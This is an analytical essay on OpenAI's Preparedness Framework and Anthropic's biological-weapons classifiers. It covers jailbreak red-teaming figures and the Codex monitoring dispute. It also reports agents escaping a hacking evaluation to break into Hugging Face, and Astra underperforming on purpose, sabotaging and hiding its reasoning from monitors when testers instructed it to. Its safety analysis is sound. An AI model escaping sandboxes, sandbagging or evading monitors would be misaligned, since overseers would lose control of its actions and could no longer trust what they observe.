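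## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: from post-mitigation scores to safeguards reports

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether it can release or continue developing its most capable models. Under the first version, from December 2023, it rated each model's risk before and after mitigations and based its decision on the second rating. Since April 2025 it has rated only what a model can do and assessed the safeguards in a separate report. In 2026 it applied the newer rules to two models with strong hacking abilities, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, while some of the safeguards were still unfinished.

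### A rating before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. In each category, OpenAI would run the same tests on a pre-mitigation version of the model, without safeguards, and a post-mitigation version, with them, and rate each version low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could fine-tune the pre-mitigation version for misuse to find the worst the model could do. The two ratings correspond to inherent and residual risk.

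OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Both rules still applied in February 2025, when OpenAI described them in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The pre-mitigation rating determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, so the company could not relax that protection by claiming that the model refused harmful requests.

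Suppose a model rates high because it can help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests and repeats the tests, and the refusals bring the rating down to medium. OpenAI may now release the model, although it still contains the same knowledge. If the refusals work less well than the tests suggested, the rating and the release decision are both wrong. Canada's discount can lower a system's rating by one level at most, but OpenAI set no such limit, so enough mitigations could in principle take a model from critical to medium.

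A promised mitigation could not lower the rating, because OpenAI had to test the model with its mitigations in place. In one of the framework's example scenarios, OpenAI's leaders approve a plan for mitigations but release the model only after further tests and an outside audit, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". In the framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations and mitigations, at intervals set by an internal advisory group.

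The method of measurement was weak because a model that refuses a test question may still answer it after a jailbreak, so a low rating could simply mean that the testers had not found one. The method also worked badly for some controls. OpenAI suggested restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible mitigation, but this doesn't change the model's answers, so repeating the tests would give the same rating and OpenAI would have had to use its judgement to lower it. In 2025 OpenAI called its own method the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

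### Capability levels and the Safeguards Report

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards no longer affect a model's level. A model's level is High if its capabilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if they open a new kind of route. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

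The general rules require different controls at different stages:

| Level | Already during development | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Security controls, including protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | Security controls and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

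In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had "specified" them. Read literally, development could resume once OpenAI had written a standard, even if it had not built the safeguards. The framework's general rule is stricter because it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

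For a High or Critical model, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how effective they are, the residual risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI also has to choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard. Its suggested measures include how much effort red-teamers need to succeed and how quickly staff can patch a known jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, and it doesn't set a maximum annual risk as a developer would under the safety case for misuse.

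The framework introduces the report as a compilation of information on "planned safeguards", but the advisory group has to judge "the safeguards in place and their effectiveness". This probably means that OpenAI drafts the report while it builds the safeguards and the group decides once they exist. But the framework doesn't require the report to label each safeguard as planned, implemented or tested, so a draft could make a control seem further along than it is.

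The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across OpenAI. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, but only the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI now commissions outside tests of safeguards only if it thinks a deployment warrants them and good testers are available. It has also given lower priority to safety drills, which could have supplied evidence of how fast it responds when a safeguard fails.

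OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague", because the standard for sufficient safeguards is that they sufficiently minimise the risk. The criticism is largely fair, because although an appendix lists useful tests, OpenAI presents them as illustrations and doesn't commit to any.

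### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests.

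The framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. The requirement has no further condition, but the explanation of the risk in the table's next column mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

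Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

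The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading, since the condition appears in the explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. OpenAI's reading would also make the requirement largely repeat another rule, under which any High model with long-range autonomy needs a Safeguards Report on misalignment. The explanation makes it plausible that OpenAI intended the condition, but OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

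OpenAI could also have accepted that the rule applied and tried to meet it. The framework's appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims that can justify a finding of low misalignment risk. To make that claim, OpenAI would have needed tests showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies.

The available evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of its multi-stage scenarios. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

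OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to measure this. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would have been necessary under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop an action in progress. It acknowledged that this implemented control would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It still took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to be misaligned. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour.

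The dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Violations can lead to penalties in the millions of dollars. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

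In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its compliance with SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. It covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for OpenAI's approach, according to the company (OpenAI, 2026).

### Jailbreaks left for later repair

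The Midas Project's complaint concerned misalignment, but OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card gives unusually detailed test results for one of them, a monitor called the Safety Reasoner that blocks dangerous requests and replies. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous requests and 88.8% of the dangerous replies. Only 37.1% of the requests it flagged were dangerous, and OpenAI warned that so many false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers.

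Red-teamers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every test example, plus 14 that worked on most. Others spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor missed and found 132 cases. OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, so it decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking" and said they "will be remediated". The repairs were planned controls, so the release decision should have given credit only for the monitor as the testers found it.

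OpenAI concluded that bypassing the monitor took a lot of effort. The 1,375 hours average about 229 per complete jailbreak, which seems to support this. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. This time and the 229-hour average are not directly comparable because the conditions differed. The institute's jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI also observed that skilled teams found jailbreaks faster.

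The case for release therefore depended heavily on OpenAI noticing and banning attackers. Hundreds of attempts would give it many chances to do so. However, OpenAI used the same monitor to select sessions for investigation, so a jailbreak that fools the monitor could also prevent the ban. The system card gives no measured success rate for the bans, though OpenAI kept some details in an internal report to avoid helping attackers.

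### Controls that did not cover an internal test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general wrote in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated as intended. An agent had reached the internet through a software vulnerability. OpenAI had relied on an implemented control without enough evidence that it worked.

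OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. But it had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training and evaluation runs in which models used tools. Coverage in the residual risk formula was zero for those runs, so the monitoring gets no credit there, however effective it was elsewhere.

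The incident revived the February dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the break-in, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

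### Astra: a pause, then a restricted release

Astra, a different model, played no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

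On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model as Critical, the first at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The release followed two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several of the controls then in operation. OpenAI's statements give this picture of the main ones:

| Control | August 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
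| Monitoring of Astra's actions and reasoning inside OpenAI | Operating | Operating |
| Isolation of training and testing systems | Partly in place, with non-compliant work paused | Stricter isolation in place, with some small experimental runs still on hold |
| Encryption of saved copies of the model | Being implemented | In place |
| Alignment evaluation that can block internal use | Stronger evidence of alignment required in training | In place |
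| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools | Not announced | Operating |
| Limits on access to advanced hacking functions | Not announced | A small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders planned |

In August OpenAI was also improving its security logs, developing automated attacks to test its own systems, and planning tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It paused the affected workloads, so it did not rely on controls that were still planned or unfinished. The pause is also easier to defend than a promise of future isolation, because a workload can't escape while it isn't running.

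It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still rewriting it. Some Astra training continued under the new security requirements. In its September announcement, OpenAI stated that safeguards for a Critical model must robustly prevent serious misuse and rapidly contain the model's unauthorised actions, and it judged Astra's safeguards good enough. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to check Astra against beforehand, and the new standard has no numerical limits.

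OpenAI published test results showing that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The strength of that result depends on the number of tests.

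Some testing was still under way when OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. On 1 September OpenAI said a new wave of red-teaming was in progress, and two days later it reported that it had carried out new rounds. A release gate should wait for the results, although this order of events does not show that the judgement was wrong.

Customers initially received a version of Astra with stricter limits on hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Restricting access has an advantage over refusals, because outsiders have to obtain access before they can try to misuse the restricted tools. OpenAI still has to choose trustworthy testers and keep other people out of their accounts.

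The monitoring covered all external use of Astra with tools, but OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the reasoning that the monitors read and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring.

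In another OpenAI test, which simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer in case alignment fails, but the two layers are not fully independent if a misaligned model can also hide its reasoning.

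Response time limits the credit for internal monitoring too. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. If staff could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. Even if OpenAI met both targets, an agent could keep acting for up to an hour after detection. For customers, OpenAI says the system stops potentially unauthorised activity automatically.

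OpenAI also continued to change how people could use Astra. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, to Astra's system card. Under the framework, a major new feature requires a new assessment if the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. Agents that run continuously may expose weaknesses that shorter tasks do not.

### Safety cases for training runs

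In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Developers mostly discuss safety cases in connection with release, so this would extend their use to training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues also want the safety argument to begin well before the model is finished.

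A safety case for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have had to include the claim that the agents could not reach the internet. The evidence could have been a series of escape attempts by people and other models, with every route they found closed before the evaluation began. For a training run like Astra's, OpenAI could also report the share of activity its monitors cover, how often they detect planted misbehaviour, and how long staff take to stop a run during a drill.

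A model also changes as it trains. Evidence that a monitor can read its reasoning in the first week may no longer hold in the sixth, particularly since Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. A safety case would therefore need fixed points at which OpenAI stops the run, or at least repeats the tests, before continuing. The 2023 framework similarly called for new evaluations whenever the effective computing power used in training more than doubled.

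Stopping a run is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring already adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. This would put the people who approve the safety case under pressure to accept weak evidence. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive could approve continued training even if the advisory group objected.

In February, OpenAI promised to clarify when internal use requires misalignment safeguards. In August, it promised to revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. When it released Astra in September, it was still using the Critical threshold from April 2025.

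## Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers: planned, tested and missing from one channel

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has publicly documented the history of a group of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It described its plan for them in October 2024, put them into operation in May 2025 and relied on them for a risk rating in February 2026. But until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed this in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and revised the February rating.

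### The plan of October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has implemented measures that keep the risk acceptable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a stronger set of those measures. It includes a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic applies the Deployment Standard when it can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

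The 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, is a "non-binding" description of safeguards that its teams were still building. The safeguards would have four layers: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and blocking new jailbreaks. Anthropic gave no delivery dates or expected success rates. These were planned controls, and Anthropic did not claim that they had reduced any risk yet.

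The security plan was harder to interpret because Anthropic listed more than a dozen measures it intended to use and said many were "already in place" without identifying which ones.

Two details of the plan mattered later. Anthropic expected to relax the safeguards for some partners, such as safety testers, but only after vetting their trustworthiness and purpose. It called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning one that makes up for a missing safeguard. It also listed consistency across platforms as a problem that needed more research.

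### The layers in operation

Anthropic first released models with the new protections in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes six layers, which supplement the models' training to refuse harmful requests:

| Layer | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Real-time classifiers | Language models read requests and answers and block dangerous ones |
| Offline monitoring | More powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks |
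| Access controls | Staff vet users whose work requires access without the real-time classifiers |
| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Threat intelligence | Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys |
| Rapid response | Engineers adjust the classifiers to block a new jailbreak, often within 1 to 10 days |

The real-time classifiers provide most of the protection, because offline monitoring, the bounty and threat intelligence only reveal that somebody has found a way past them.

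The deployment standard requires Anthropic to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in each. It set no maximum annual risk of the kind Clymer and colleagues recommend, because it thought nobody had solid statistics to base one on. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against unlikely routes too or to stop every attack.

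### The tests and their limits

Anthropic tested the classifiers with people and with automated attacks:

| Test | Version tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public challenge to get eight questions about chemical weapons answered | Earlier | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, 4 answered all eight |
| More than 3,000 hours of attacks by 405 invited red-teamers | Earlier | No universal jailbreak that gave nearly full detail on most questions |
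| Attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing that had extracted at least half the detail | Earlier and release candidate | 93.1% blocked by the earlier version, 98.3% by the release candidate |
| 25 harmful biology questions rewritten with known jailbreaks, 10,000 examples in all | Release candidate | 99.7% blocked |
| Requests and answers from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | Release candidate | 100% blocked |
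| Two public sets of questions on hazardous biology and virology | Release candidate | 64.6% and 72.3% blocked |

Both public sets leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in them. The results in the last row are therefore less bad than they look.

The four people who answered all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After answering seven, each spent at least three more hours on the last one. They also had a grader, which a real attacker would not have, to tell them whether their answers were good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question.

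Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the answers worse. Its graders counted the specific details in each answer, and across the eight questions the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 details, compared with 7.0 from an unguarded model. But Anthropic acknowledged that the testers moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. An attacker who kept going could probably get more detail. On one question, the jailbroken answers contained slightly more detail than the unguarded ones.

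The strongest evidence from human testers was for classifiers that Anthropic didn't release. The deployed versions were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that these changes might make them less robust. The public challenge concerned chemical weapons, while most of the automated tests concerned biology. A LOPA analyst would ask for evidence specific to each domain.

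The automated tests partly filled this gap, because they compared the old and new versions on the same attacks. The share that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. But the comparison would overstate the improvement if Anthropic had used some of those attacks to train the newer version. The 10,000 examples behind the 99.7% result came from only 25 underlying questions, so they covered differences in phrasing better than the range of questions an attacker might ask.

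Anthropic also tested its rapid response, using about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which it split in half by date. A language model generated variations on the jailbreaks in the first half, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another one or two, though deployment could take days.

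This is better evidence than a promise to respond quickly, because the second half of the data represented attacks that Anthropic had not yet seen. It doesn't show how soon Anthropic would learn of a new jailbreak, which depends on the monitoring, bounty and threat intelligence.

### Why Anthropic judged the safeguards sufficient

Anthropic assumed that an attacker with little expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that works on almost any question and preserves most of the model's ability. For ordinary models without such classifiers, anyone could find such a jailbreak with an internet search. Anthropic considered this the most important danger and designed the layers to remove it.

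It expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often jailbreaks are found and how quickly they are fixed. If each one stayed usable for five days, a limit of one day in ten would allow about seven a year, and one day in five about fifteen.

Anthropic then considered six other routes and judged each of them unlikely. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, exploit a trusted user's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a copy that somebody else had stolen, or ask a series of harmless-looking questions. The large bounty, $26,000 for about 50 hours of work, or $520 an hour, makes it less attractive to keep a jailbreak secret. Anthropic admitted that it had less protection against attackers who need only a little help, or who choose a kind of weapon it had not concentrated on.

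In a footnote, Anthropic also considered the possibility that its output classifiers would stop working and the model would answer harmful requests. It would treat such a period like one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, though worse, and it expected these periods to be rare. One had just begun on the contractors' platforms and would last eleven months.

### A narrower security standard

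The classifiers protect a model only while it runs on systems Anthropic controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so the argument for releasing the model also depended on the ASL-3 Security Standard.

Anthropic narrowed that standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before first applying it. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to sell the weights with no government involved.

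On its policy page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and gave no reasons there, referring readers to the policy's changelog. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic later wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer could currently meet a standard that included sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. If so, Anthropic may have promised more in the earlier wording than anyone could deliver.

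Critics doubted that Anthropic met even the narrower standard. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that the standard still covered corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether the standard applies can depend on how Anthropic classifies the thief. A cloud company employee with access to the servers that run Claude might count as an outside spy, whom the standard covers, or as a sophisticated insider, whom the standard has excluded since May 2025.

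Anthropic published the exclusion, which is better than claiming protection that doesn't exist. But the change did not make the weights harder to steal. An assessor calculating residual risk still has to include the excluded attackers, and give no credit against them for controls that Anthropic does not claim will stop them. The timing also weakens the standard as a release gate. When a developer relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the old requirement was unreasonable or the developer would have failed it.

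### The February 2026 rating

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to rate the risk from all of the company's models together. One risk category was "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which individuals or small groups with limited resources might obtain with a model's help. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, so the rating did not depend on the models lacking that knowledge. Alongside the rating, Anthropic listed its protections for models like Opus 4.6: real-time classifiers tested through red-teaming and bug bounties, fixes for known jailbreaks, searches for new ones, measures against theft, and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers.

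By then the classifiers had been running for nine months, and a good deal of test evidence supported them. Anyone who checked only whether they existed and how well they worked would have found the rating reasonable. Anthropic had also described the report as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally, so readers had reason to think Anthropic had considered every place where people used the models.

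Outside review might not have caught the mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is a separate risk category (METR, 2026).

### Eleven months without the classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the results in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the August disclosure in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just choose between prepared answers.

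The cause was a flag (a setting attached to the traffic) that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have detected. Reviewers therefore never saw that traffic, and the only way to find a dangerous conversation later was to search the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors" (CB-1 is its label for the non-novel category). It added that before April 2026 someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

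These contractors were in effect exempt from the classifiers, like the trusted users in the February report. In 2024 Anthropic had planned to vet exempt users as the compensating control, but on these platforms the flag granted the exemption without any vetting.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything the users had written during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same breakdown as The Next Web:

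| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other users of the platforms | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

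Anthropic nevertheless changed the earlier rating. It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The Next Web reports that Anthropic now considers the risk at that time to have been "low", while Clubic gives the new rating as "low but not negligible". In both accounts the rating rose by one grade although the models had not changed, much as the estimate for the pressure vessel rose when a reviewer found the shared sensor.

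### Effectiveness tested, coverage assumed

Anthropic had spent thousands of hours measuring how effective the classifiers were. Their credit depends just as much on coverage, but there Anthropic appears to have relied on the assumption that every user outside the company would reach the models through the classifiers unless it had decided otherwise.

The word "coverage" may have obscured this. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described some of its automated tests as "coverage evaluations", but these measured the range of harmful topics that the classifiers recognised, not the share of conversations on which they ran. Even a perfect result would not have shown whether the classifiers ran on the contractors' platforms.

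Missing coverage does more damage when a control is otherwise good. Suppose that the classifiers block 98.3% of harmful attempts wherever they run, as the release candidate did with the bug-bounty attacks:

| Share of harmful attempts made on an unprotected channel | Share of all harmful attempts that nothing blocks |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 3.7% |
| 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 21.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

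If 2% of attempts go through the unprotected channel, more than twice as many succeed as when none do. At 5.3%, the new classifiers do no better than the old ones. The real share is unknown. Contractors may have made almost none of the harmful attempts, in which case the first row is close to the truth. But the last row applies to anyone who knew about the unprotected channel, because they would have used it every time.

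The other layers gave little protection here. Offline review depended on flags that nobody recorded. The bounty paid people to break the classifiers, not to look for places where they were absent. Threat-intelligence firms searched for jailbreaks, which a contractor on these platforms might hardly have needed. If the models had their usual training to refuse harmful requests, it was still an obstacle, but Anthropic had written that well-known jailbreaks can defeat such training in most AI models. This was a common-cause failure, because a single setting had removed both the main control and the records that could have revealed its absence.

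### Checks that would have found the gap

The simplest check would have been to log in as a contractor and send a request that the classifiers were known to block. If the classifiers stop 98.3% of such requests and failures are independent, two requests in a row would get through only about once in 3,500 tries, so two unblocked requests would have been almost conclusive evidence that the classifiers were missing. Measuring a control's effectiveness takes many skilled people, but anyone can check in a few minutes whether it is switched on, and a developer can automate that check to run daily on every channel.

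The tester also needs to check that the blocked request appears in the log. Otherwise a fault that disabled only the logging would go unnoticed.

Anthropic could also have compared the number of exchanges on the platforms, about 400,000 a day, with the number that the classifiers had checked. The two should have been equal. Even without that comparison, somebody could have asked why no alerts had arrived in eleven months. Red-teamers on these platforms were trying to obtain harmful answers, and Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 of their transcripts, so working classifiers with working logs would probably have raised many alerts.

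A third possibility was to restrict the flag to Anthropic employees' accounts, which would have sent the contractors' traffic through the classifiers by default. The company could also have made every exemption expire unless somebody renewed it and gave a reason.

Anthropic had planned checks of this kind. It wrote in the 2025 safeguards report that it would list its deployed models "across different surfaces", meaning the products and channels through which people use them, and assess whether each still had classifiers, access controls, monitoring and rapid response. It also described ongoing tests for consistency between surfaces and promised to take corrective action within 30 days of learning about any change that could materially weaken its argument.

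Since Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a risk surface, it probably left them off the list. The tests could then have worked perfectly on the listed channels and still missed the feedback platforms. To avoid this, a developer needs to build the list from traffic records or access keys, which show every route people use to reach the models. A product list compiled from memory can omit the same channels that the designers of the safeguards forgot.

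The inventory was therefore also a control, and in May 2025 it was partly planned. Anthropic argued that its safeguards would remain sufficient because it would monitor them across surfaces. An assessor who accepted that argument gave credit for checks without seeing which channels they had covered.

Anthropic does recheck effectiveness when it changes a classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the classifier for a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to block fewer harmless requests, then checked that it still generally reacted to dangerous ones. A new channel, or a new use of an old setting, calls for the same kind of check even if the classifier stays the same.

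### Did the gap raise real-world risk?

Anthropic's view that the gap probably did no harm is reasonable. Very few people want to make a biological weapon, and an attacker would have had to join a vendor, receive suitable work and notice that the model answered questions the classifiers would normally block. The retrospective search covered the whole period. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also cited how short most of the conversations were, which fits Anthropic's assumption that a novice needs help over weeks.

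Short conversations don't rule out sustained help, because one person could have had many of them. The 50,000 contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens Anthropic thought an attacker would need. To rule it out, reviewers would have to group the transcripts by person and look for related questions over time.

The search may also have missed some dangerous conversations, because Sonnet 5 looked for harmful biological content in what people had written, and one of the routes Anthropic had listed in 2025 was a series of questions that each look harmless. If Sonnet 5 recognised nine in ten dangerous conversations, the 62 transcripts from other users would imply about seven more that it missed. If it recognised half, they would imply about another 62. Anthropic could estimate the share it recognises by hiding known dangerous conversations among the transcripts and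 counting how many it finds.

Staff sampled only the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic had suggested that a malicious contractor might use a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions would look like part of the work. If the 30 sampled transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, a random sample would have had about a 5% chance of missing every concerning transcript even if there were 34 of them. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with the search of 133 million exchanges that Anthropic had just done.

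A second incident on the same platforms shows that some contractors did look for access they were not supposed to have. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks and Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged it.

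Later events also show that people who are blocked may look for a way around the block. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked Claude in May 2026 to help draft a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. The classifiers flagged the request and Claude refused it. The user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. The same request on a feedback platform a few months earlier would have produced no alert.

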